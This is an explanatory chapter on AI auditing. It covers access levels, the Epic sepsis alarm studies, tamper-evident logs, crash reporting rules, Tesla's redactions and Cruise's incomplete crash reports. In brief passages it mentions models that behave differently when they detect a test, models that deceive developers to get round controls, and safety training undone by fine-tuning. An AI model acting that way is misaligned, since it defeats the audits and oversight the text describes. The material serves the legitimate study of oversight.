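An engineer at the taxi company can replay the sudden braking because the company holds the recordings, the software and the weights. An outside auditor can use only what the company, a customer or the law makes available. The table shows how this limits an audit of a hospital alarm.

| What the auditor has | A question it can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
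| Published results | Do the company's claims agree with one another? | Whether the results are right |
| Unlimited queries | What score does an invented patient get? | The response to inputs nobody tried |
| Logs of live use | How many cases did the alarm catch, and how early? | How it would do at another hospital |
| Training data and documents | Which patients did developers use, and what counted as a case? | What the finished model does |
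| Weights | Which small changes to the inputs raise the score most? | Why the developers built it that way |
| Interviews with staff | What did the company's own tests find? | Whatever the staff did not look for |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into four kinds. Black-box access only lets an auditor query the system. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a language model gave to each word. White-box access adds the weights and the freedom to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers documents, data, source code and the company's own test results. An auditor may have the weights without knowing what data produced them, or the reverse.

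### What queries can't settle

Although queries can reveal failures, no finite number of them can prove that a system has none, and the 3/n rule doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses. An auditor who has the weights can calculate in one pass how a small change to each input value would affect the output, and use this to search for the worst input. With queries alone, the simplest way to get the same information is to change one value at a time. For an image network with 150,528 input values, that takes 150,529 queries, or nearly two hours at 42 milliseconds each, for a single step of the search. Some methods need fewer queries but give only estimates.

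An auditor who can only query a system also can't test its parts separately. Many chatbots combine a language model with a filter that blocks harmful answers, and an auditor who sees a refusal can't tell which of the two produced it. If the company later sells the model without the filter, the audit may no longer apply. Casper and colleagues also cite studies in which researchers undid almost all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples. An auditor who can retrain the model can check for abilities that the safety training hid but didn't remove. This check matters most if the weights might leak or customers can fine-tune the model.

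White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor limited to queries can only collect examples of unadjusted answers. If the auditor can also see the model's internal activity, they can train a classifier to predict from it whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model is probably not using the information. One failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a better classifier might succeed.

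*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system, work whatever its design, and carry less risk than handing over the weights. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this doesn't hold for models that behave differently when they detect a test. Both papers accept that queries are useful, so their practical disagreement is over which audits need more than queries.

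### Why developers withhold more

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, or weights that criminals could misuse. Some have also argued that auditors don't need deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and describe several compromises.

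Auditors can run their programs on the company's computers, so that the weights never leave. The company still has to check what the programs send back. If an auditor knows that a unit received an input of 2 and learns that the weighted input was 0.074, the auditor can work out that the weight is 0.037. Repeating this could reveal the whole network, so the two sides need someone to settle disputes over particular requests. Alternatively, the company can give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data.

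Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from their competitors.

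### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released an alarm for it in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A trained reader can follow a model this simple, so the alarm was a black box mainly because Epic kept the model secret.

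Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and four without it score 2, 3, 5 and 7. The 9 is higher than all four scores of the patients without sepsis, and the 4 is higher than two of them. The patient with sepsis therefore has the higher score in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 6/8, or 0.75.

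In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis alarm on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. Set to sound at a score of 6, the alarm caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (33 percent) and missed 1,709. It sounded in 6,971 stays (18 percent), so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

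Even that overstates the help, because doctors had already given all but 183 of the 843 patients antibiotics in time. That is one patient without timely antibiotics for every 38 stays with an alert. Staff would also have more work if they responded to every alert instead of just the first. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would then check 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

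The number of alerts per true case also depends on how common sepsis is. If half as many Michigan patients had developed sepsis, and the alarm had still sounded for the same share of patients with it and the same share without it, staff would have had to check about 16 patients for each true case. The AUC would have been the same, so a hospital can't work out from the AUC alone how many alerts it will get per true case.

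In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the alarm, which caught only a third of cases, would have caught even fewer. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

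Epic and the Michigan team probably reported different accuracy because they measured different things. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated each from when a clinician intervened. Billing practices vary, and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition.

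To show that the alarm performed poorly, the researchers needed its scores, the time of each score and the patients' outcomes, none of which an auditor could get by sending queries. They did not need the weights. To explain the poor result, they needed to know how Epic had chosen its cases, which is outside-the-box information.

### Scores that follow the doctors

Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect an infection. If the order raises a patient's sepsis score, the alarm will look accurate but only repeat what doctors already suspect. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults that tested for this by excluding scores recorded after certain points in the hospital stay. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with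 only those from before a blood culture was ordered.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two Houston emergency departments, where the model triggered alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. For patients with sepsis, the median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun. These hospitals set the alert threshold at 6 on Epic's recommendation, which weakens the company's objection to the Michigan study.

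The Houston results also depend heavily on the time window. Thirty-one percent of alerts were for patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 7.6 percent were followed by sepsis within six hours. The researchers report that the alarm caught 14.7 percent of cases within that window, but this leaves out 1,703 patients whose alert came at some other time. Counting them as cases lowers the figure to 10 percent.

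### The second version

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses a large set of decision trees instead of the regression and adopts Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ damage. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients' data.

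*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it relies much less on what staff have already done.

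The alarm burden is still high. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of cases, staff would have to check four to eight patients for each true case, or respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The 60 percent excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score then. These patients made up 30 percent of cases at Michigan, so the alarm would catch only about 42 percent of all cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

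*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrained copy of a sepsis prediction model in shadow mode at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. The AUC also depended on the mix of patients. In about 68 percent of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. When only patients admitted from the emergency department were counted, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

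In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the version without local retraining in shadow mode at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. The usual method takes each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one, but it leaves out false alerts from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

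Many hospitals mute the alarm for a while after each alert. Muting it for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because a false alert can silence a later true one. Retraining might have helped, since the retrained copies in the other two studies scored between 0.75 and 0.85 when researchers judged each prediction separately over 8 or 12 hours.

The table counts each visit once. The studies used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis, so the rows are not a ranking.

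| Hospitals and version | Visits | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | Visits with an alert per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | 38,455 | 2,552 | 33% | 1,709 | 8.3 |
| Houston, version 1 | 145,885 | 5,433 | 41% | 3,180 | 3.2 |
| Tufts, version 2 | 31,951 | 1,049 | 62% | 399 | 6.9 |
| Mass General Brigham, version 2 | 198,494 | 5,832 | 82% | About 1,030 | 8.7 |

Houston has the fewest alerts per true case partly because its count includes alerts that came after sepsis had begun.

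### When treatment changes the answer

Once staff act on an alarm, they change the outcomes that an auditor would use to judge it, so the alarm looks less accurate the better their treatment works. Suppose an alarm for heart failure sounds for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of them would collapse, along with 10 of the other 900. Staff treat the patients with alerts and prevent 30 collapses. An auditor who counts the remaining 20 concludes that 20 percent of alerts were correct, when the real figure is 50 percent. The share of collapses that the alarm caught also appears to fall, from 83 percent (50 of 60) to 67 percent (20 of 30).

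The error can also run the other way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that helps decide who gets a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. The model gives certain transplant patients a 9 percent chance of survival, and the hospital refuses the machine to anyone below 10 percent. These patients die, which makes the model look right, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at zero.

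Sepsis audits have a similar problem because, under Sepsis-3, an infection counts only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can help make the patient a recorded case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version went live.

### Study designs that cope

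The cleanest remedy is to test in shadow mode before the alarm goes live, as the hospitals in Boston did, but a hospital can't easily return to shadow mode once staff rely on the alerts. An auditor can still discard every score from after staff first suspected the illness, so that the alarm gets no credit for following them, but the result can depend on the cut-off. Dutta and colleagues found that stopping at the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture made almost no difference under Sepsis-3, but stopping at the first order for lactate, another blood test, lowered the AUC to 0.75.

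A hospital that already uses an alarm could withhold alerts from a few patients at random. Withholding them in 5 percent of the Michigan stays would have left about 128 cases unaffected by alerts, enough to measure a 60 percent catch rate to within about 8.5 percentage points. But those patients might come to harm, particularly once the alarm is part of normal care.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose correcting the figures instead. Let C be the change that the alarm causes in the share of all patients who collapse. They estimate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it:

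C = (effect on those treated now × share treated now) − (effect on those treated before × share treated before)

If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 40 percentage points, and the alarm raises the share treated from 5 to 12.5 percent, then C = (−0.4 × 0.125) − (−0.4 × 0.05) = −0.03. The corrected share of correct alerts is

observed share − C / share of patients with an alert = 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.50,

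which is the true figure in the heart-failure example. The method worked well in simulations, but it needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. It also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's alarm produces a new score every 15 minutes.

To find out whether an alarm saves lives, researchers can randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use it or not, then compare deaths. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Comparing deaths before and after installation is cheaper but less reliable. Dutta and colleagues cite one such study of Epic's alarm, in which the odds of a sepsis patient dying in hospital fell by 44 percent. But the study identified patients by billing codes, and staff may have begun recording milder cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, and the hospital then starts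 recording 40 milder cases, two of whom die, the death rate falls from 20 to about 16 percent even if the alarm saves no one.

### What the audit trail must hold

For these corrections, an auditor needs more than the alarm's scores. As well as the inputs, timings and software version that engineers need to replay a decision, the log should include:

- every score, including those too low to trigger an alert, and the threshold
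- when the alert appeared, who saw it and whether anyone had muted it
- when staff ordered tests and treatment
- the patient's outcome, and the definition used to record it.

An auditor can misjudge when a model received its data or when staff could see its alerts. A test result may reach the model hours after a nurse took the sample, and in Houston an alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart.

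Developers often log too little. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects and found that developers recorded ordinary performance but not measures of fairness, privacy or explanation. The researchers chose projects that showed some concern for these matters, so other projects may well log even less.

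An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. Engineers can ensure this with a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, use one in a prototype for credit decisions:

- The program signs a record of each decision, with its inputs, output, time and model version, and takes its fingerprint.
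- It joins the fingerprints in groups of 32, takes the fingerprint of each group, and repeats this until a single one, called the root, is left.
- It signs the root and links it to the previous one, so altering an old record would break the chain.

An auditor who holds the root can check one record without seeing the rest. According to Kareem and Çeliktaş, checking one of 10,000 records takes three fingerprints, one for each level of grouping. In a standard design, the auditor would need the other 31 fingerprints in each group, up to 93 in total, which is still only a few kilobytes.

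This method shows that a record has not changed, but the record could have been false from the start. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume an honest company. A dishonest company that kept all the roots to itself could rebuild the whole chain, so an outsider should receive each root as soon as the company creates it. The auditor should also count the records. An alarm that scores a patient every 15 minutes produces 96 records a day, and fewer means some are missing.

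### Why an audit expires

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. An update can also invalidate an audit immediately. The Michigan results for version 1 are almost no help in judging version 2, which has a different design and definition of sepsis. But more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, so the audit remained relevant to them.

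Local retraining also means that an audit of one copy may not apply to another. By that date, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and each may have its own copy. At the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that borrowed another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more alerts. An audit report should therefore state the version, threshold, local training, patients and case definition it covers.

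Small hospitals may have too few cases to repeat the audit in time. Measuring a 60 percent catch rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 cases. The three Tufts hospitals had that many in four weeks. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 cases between them in 24 weeks, so together they would need about 20 months. They could pool their results with similar hospitals, as long as they all run the same copy of the system.

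### What outsiders can demand

In late 2026, an independent evaluator's access to a system still depends largely on who holds the data. Hospitals can evaluate Epic's alarm because they keep the scores and the patients' records, and the studies described here all had authors from hospitals that used the alarm. Epic's customers can also get full details of how it developed version 2, according to Dutta and colleagues. Researchers elsewhere need a hospital's cooperation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could check Waymo's crash rate only because the company chose to publish its mileage.

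Anyone can query a public chatbot or download an open-weight model and examine its weights. For other models, access to weights, training data or unreleased versions generally requires an invitation. The outside audits of the leading private models that Casper and colleagues knew of in January 2024 were voluntary and relied on queries and limited documents. They also cited an American executive order that required some developers to share test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it a year later.

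The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them, including their source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Under the original timetable, the Commission can fine developers who refuse access from August 2026. Evaluators the Commission has not appointed still have to ask the developer for access. A hospital or city buying a system has more leverage before it signs the contract, when it can insist on complete logs, notice of every update and the right to publish what its auditors find.

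## Reporting failures, and what public accounts leave out

People who share a road with driverless taxis have no contract with the operator, so they can't insist on logs or notice of updates. They learn about failures from official reports, company statements and the news. The table lists seven things an outsider needs from such an account to judge whether a failure could happen again, and shows which of them Waymo's recall filing on school buses provides.

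| Item | Question it answers | Waymo's filing of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What did the system do, and who was at risk? | Described step by step |
| Software version | Which other copies have the fault? | The release of 20 August 2025 |
| Conditions | Where else could it happen? | Encounters with stopped school buses |
| Exposure (miles or uses) | How often does it happen? | The number of vehicles, but not of encounters |
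| Cause | Could the same cause produce other failures? | Explained |
| Fix | What did the company change? | Explained |
| Evidence that the fix worked | Has the failure become rarer? | No test results |

Waymo could have reported in one sentence how often its cars encountered stopped buses and how well the fix worked. If, for example, its cars had driven off too early in 24 of 8,000 encounters before the fix and in 2 of 9,000 afterwards, the rate would have fallen by 93 percent.

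### The American order on crash reports

The main American rule on reporting is an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to the manufacturers and operators named in an attached list. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person remains responsible for driving.

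A crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

- Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing.
- They have until the 15th of the following month to report other crashes of automated driving systems that cause more than $1,000 of damage. Cheaper crashes count only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.
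- They must update a five-day report by the 15th of the month after they learn something important that is new.

The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's claim, even if nobody has verified it. A late or incomplete report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Earlier versions were stricter. The law firm Buchalter (2023) describes the original deadlines as one day for the first report and ten days for an update. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) replaced that version, and the 2025 order extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also dropped towing as a trigger for driver-assistance reports and introduced the $1,000 threshold. If another driver now bumps a stationary robotaxi from behind and does $600 of damage, the company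 doesn't have to report it. The number of reports could therefore have fallen after June 2025 even if the cars crashed just as often.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report a car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone. NHTSA had to learn of those events from the news. Companies don't have to report their mileage either, which is why the IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals.

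Most of the information in a crash report is public, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep three answers confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. They must justify each request and, in the written account, mark the specific words they want removed. NHTSA can refuse. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the agency in May that it was concerned about these exemptions because researchers and the public can use the written account to learn how a crash happened.

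### What Tesla withholds

Tesla uses all three exemptions in almost every driver-assistance report it files. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), the company has reported nearly 4,000 crashes, about 85 percent of the industry's total, and has blacked out the written account in 99.9 percent of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none, which shows that the rules don't require companies to withhold these accounts.

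The 85 percent figure is of little use for judging safety, as Lambert acknowledges, because Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's. Tesla's rate of reported crashes would be less than a third of the other companies' combined rate if its customers drove 95 percent of the industry's assisted miles, but nearly four times the others' rate if they drove 60 percent. A company whose cars report crashes automatically will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

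Lambert's publication, Electrek, has been matching the redacted reports to crashes in the local news. The reports still show the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time, which is often enough to identify the crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of the matches, one in Florida on 6 October 2025 and one in Arizona on 31 October. In each, a 2020 Model 3 was stationary in a motorway lane at night when another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the driver. Tesla's reports list driver assistance as verified to be engaged in both cars.

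The matches show what happened but not why the cars had stopped. The software may have stopped them by mistake or because the driver didn't respond to a warning, or the driver may have braked. We can't tell which from the word "engaged", because under NHTSA's definition the system could have switched off 20 seconds before the impact. The written account and the software version might distinguish these cases, but Tesla withheld both.

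Tesla says the information is confidential business information. When The Washington Post went to court to obtain such details, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performs. Tesla has a real commercial interest in preventing that, but safety researchers need the same information for the same purpose. NHTSA could replace each version's name with a code, which would let outsiders see whether crashes cluster in one release. Tesla's argument is weaker for the written account of a crash, because rivals learn little about its software from details such as which lane a truck was in, and the company can black out individual sentences.

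The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April 2026. Popa reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

### One sentence about the Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that Tesla certified the Cybercab and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September. The agency opened an inquiry the same day into the data behind the certification and how far Tesla had decided that particular standards did not apply to the car.

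A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) gives the example of a standard that requires drivers to work the brakes with a foot control, which the Cybercab doesn't have. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Its public answer was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

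NHTSA has Tesla's full answer and can investigate, but the secrecy prevents anyone else from checking the agency's work. Tesla's view of which standards apply to its car is a legal position that would be of little use to a competitor, unlike test results and design drawings, which may well be trade secrets. NHTSA can still reject the claim of confidentiality in whole or in part.

### Missing counts in the Waymo recall query

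When NHTSA opens an investigation, it publishes a short document with a table of incidents, divided by who reported them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (January 2026) lists one crash, one injury and no deaths, and has nothing in the column for the manufacturer's own reports.

The document that opened recall query RQ26006, on school buses, is less complete. Bot Mutiny, which read it in full, reports that NHTSA marked both Waymo's count and the total as confidential. The only number the document shows is eight citations from the Austin school district, listed under "other". Readers could have worked out Waymo's count by subtracting those eight from the total, so NHTSA had to withhold both to keep either confidential. The agency says only that it found "a large number" of incidents.

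Eight is certainly too low, because Austin's schools had counted 24 passes by mid-January. Bot Mutiny adds that Atlanta's schools had recorded six. NHTSA had earlier asked Waymo about encounters as well as incidents, so Waymo presumably supplied the hidden figures in its answers. If so, the agency may have the numbers that would show whether the fix worked.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

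Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the lights. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her.

Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Their reports, published in January 2024, describe what the car did next:

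- The software detected a collision but had lost track of the woman, and it wrongly classed the collision as an impact from the side.
- It therefore tried to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was.
- The car moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles an hour, with the woman underneath.
- It stopped when one wheel turned at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a possible fault.

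One of the side cameras could see the woman's legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Pulling over is a common fallback for a driverless car, but in this crash it made the outcome worse.

In its November 2023 recall filing, which covered 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5 and 39 percent, so having no such crash would have been weak evidence that the cars did not have the fault.

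On 3 October, Cruise staff spoke to the mayor's office, NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman. The staff planned to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, received the video on 19 October.

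Cruise gave reporters less information than it gave officials. Its public statement described the Nissan's role and said that the Cruise car had braked hard, and the video the company showed reporters ended before the dragging. The first version of the statement may have been an honest mistake, because Cruise issued it before its staff had seen the full video. But the company kept giving the same account after they had seen it. The public learned of the dragging on 24 October, when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits.

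According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise's written one-day report and ten-day update to the agency also omitted the dragging. Anyone who read only those reports would have concluded that a human driver caused the crash and that the taxi did all it could to avoid it. The omission was so effective partly because the first conclusion is largely true.

| Authority | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
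| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

These fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. NHTSA's order also required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates and traffic citations, which covers much of what the standing order leaves out.

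Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Quinn Emanuel's report is still the best account of who knew what and when, but Cruise paid for it, so the admission deserves more weight on the question of intent.

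### What AI developers have to report

No law yet requires AI developers to report failures as routinely as car companies must under the standing order. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in running power grids, to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

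Article 73 of the EU AI Act took effect in August 2026 but covers almost nothing so far, because negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the Act will leave cars mainly to vehicle law. For AI in medical devices, such as a hospital alarm, Article 73 will cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already has its own incident reporting.

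Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice that sets deadlines for these reports, which should include the chain of events, the model involved, an analysis of the cause and the company's response.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office:

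- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

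| Rule | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | 5 days, or the following month | The public, except for three answers |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National authorities |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (code of practice) | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |
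| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state, which publishes an anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |

If a software agent wiped a power company's servers and caused $20 million of damage but hurt nobody, its developer would probably have to report the incident in Europe as serious harm to property. California's law, SB 53, would not require a report unless the model had also deceived the developer. The break-ins that Anthropic's models carried out during security tests also appear to fall outside SB 53, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. If so, the public knows about them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

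A report under SB 53 must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to state the number of uses, the cause or the fix. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers can't use that law to get a copy.

### Measuring what developers disclose

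The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what AI developers publish voluntarily. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, models, safety tests and users. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

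The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies between editions, so some of the 17-point fall comes from a harder test. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers is better evidence, because they faced the same questions in the same year. That gap is 81 points, which is hard to explain by differences in the commercial and safety concerns that the companies' models raise. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company would gain a point for publishing its error rate even if the rate were very high.

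The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents, including chatbots that can act, web browsers and tools for businesses. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 agents that work with the least supervision had published safety tests of the agent itself. Developers may have tested the language models underlying the other nine, but such tests don't show how the agent behaves in a closed loop.

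### How news stories describe these systems

Large studies of AI news have mostly counted topics, sources and tone. They show where reporters get their information and what they emphasise, but they don't give a reliable figure for how many stories mention an error rate or the conditions of a test.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) covered 399 articles published in five newspapers between 2009 and 2018. The articles discussed benefits more often than risks, but were more specific about the risks. Frost and Carter (2020) analysed 136 stories about AI for medical screening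 and diagnosis, and found that the stories rarely discussed the technology's ethical, legal and social implications.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) came closer to addressing technical limits. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they analysed more than 50 articles from major publications and listed recurring faults, such as repeating a company's claims without checking them and leaving out a tool's limitations. Because they were looking for faults, their list shows which kinds occur but not how common each is in AI news as a whole.

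The best numbers come from health reporting in general. Schwitzer (2014) describes a project in which reviewers graded 1,889 American news stories about treatments, tests and other medical products on ten criteria. Most stories were unsatisfactory on five: costs, benefits, harms, the quality of the evidence and comparison with alternatives. The criteria for benefits, harms and evidence correspond roughly to error rates and test conditions. Stories about AI may be better or worse, and all of these studies predate the chatbots that now dominate coverage.

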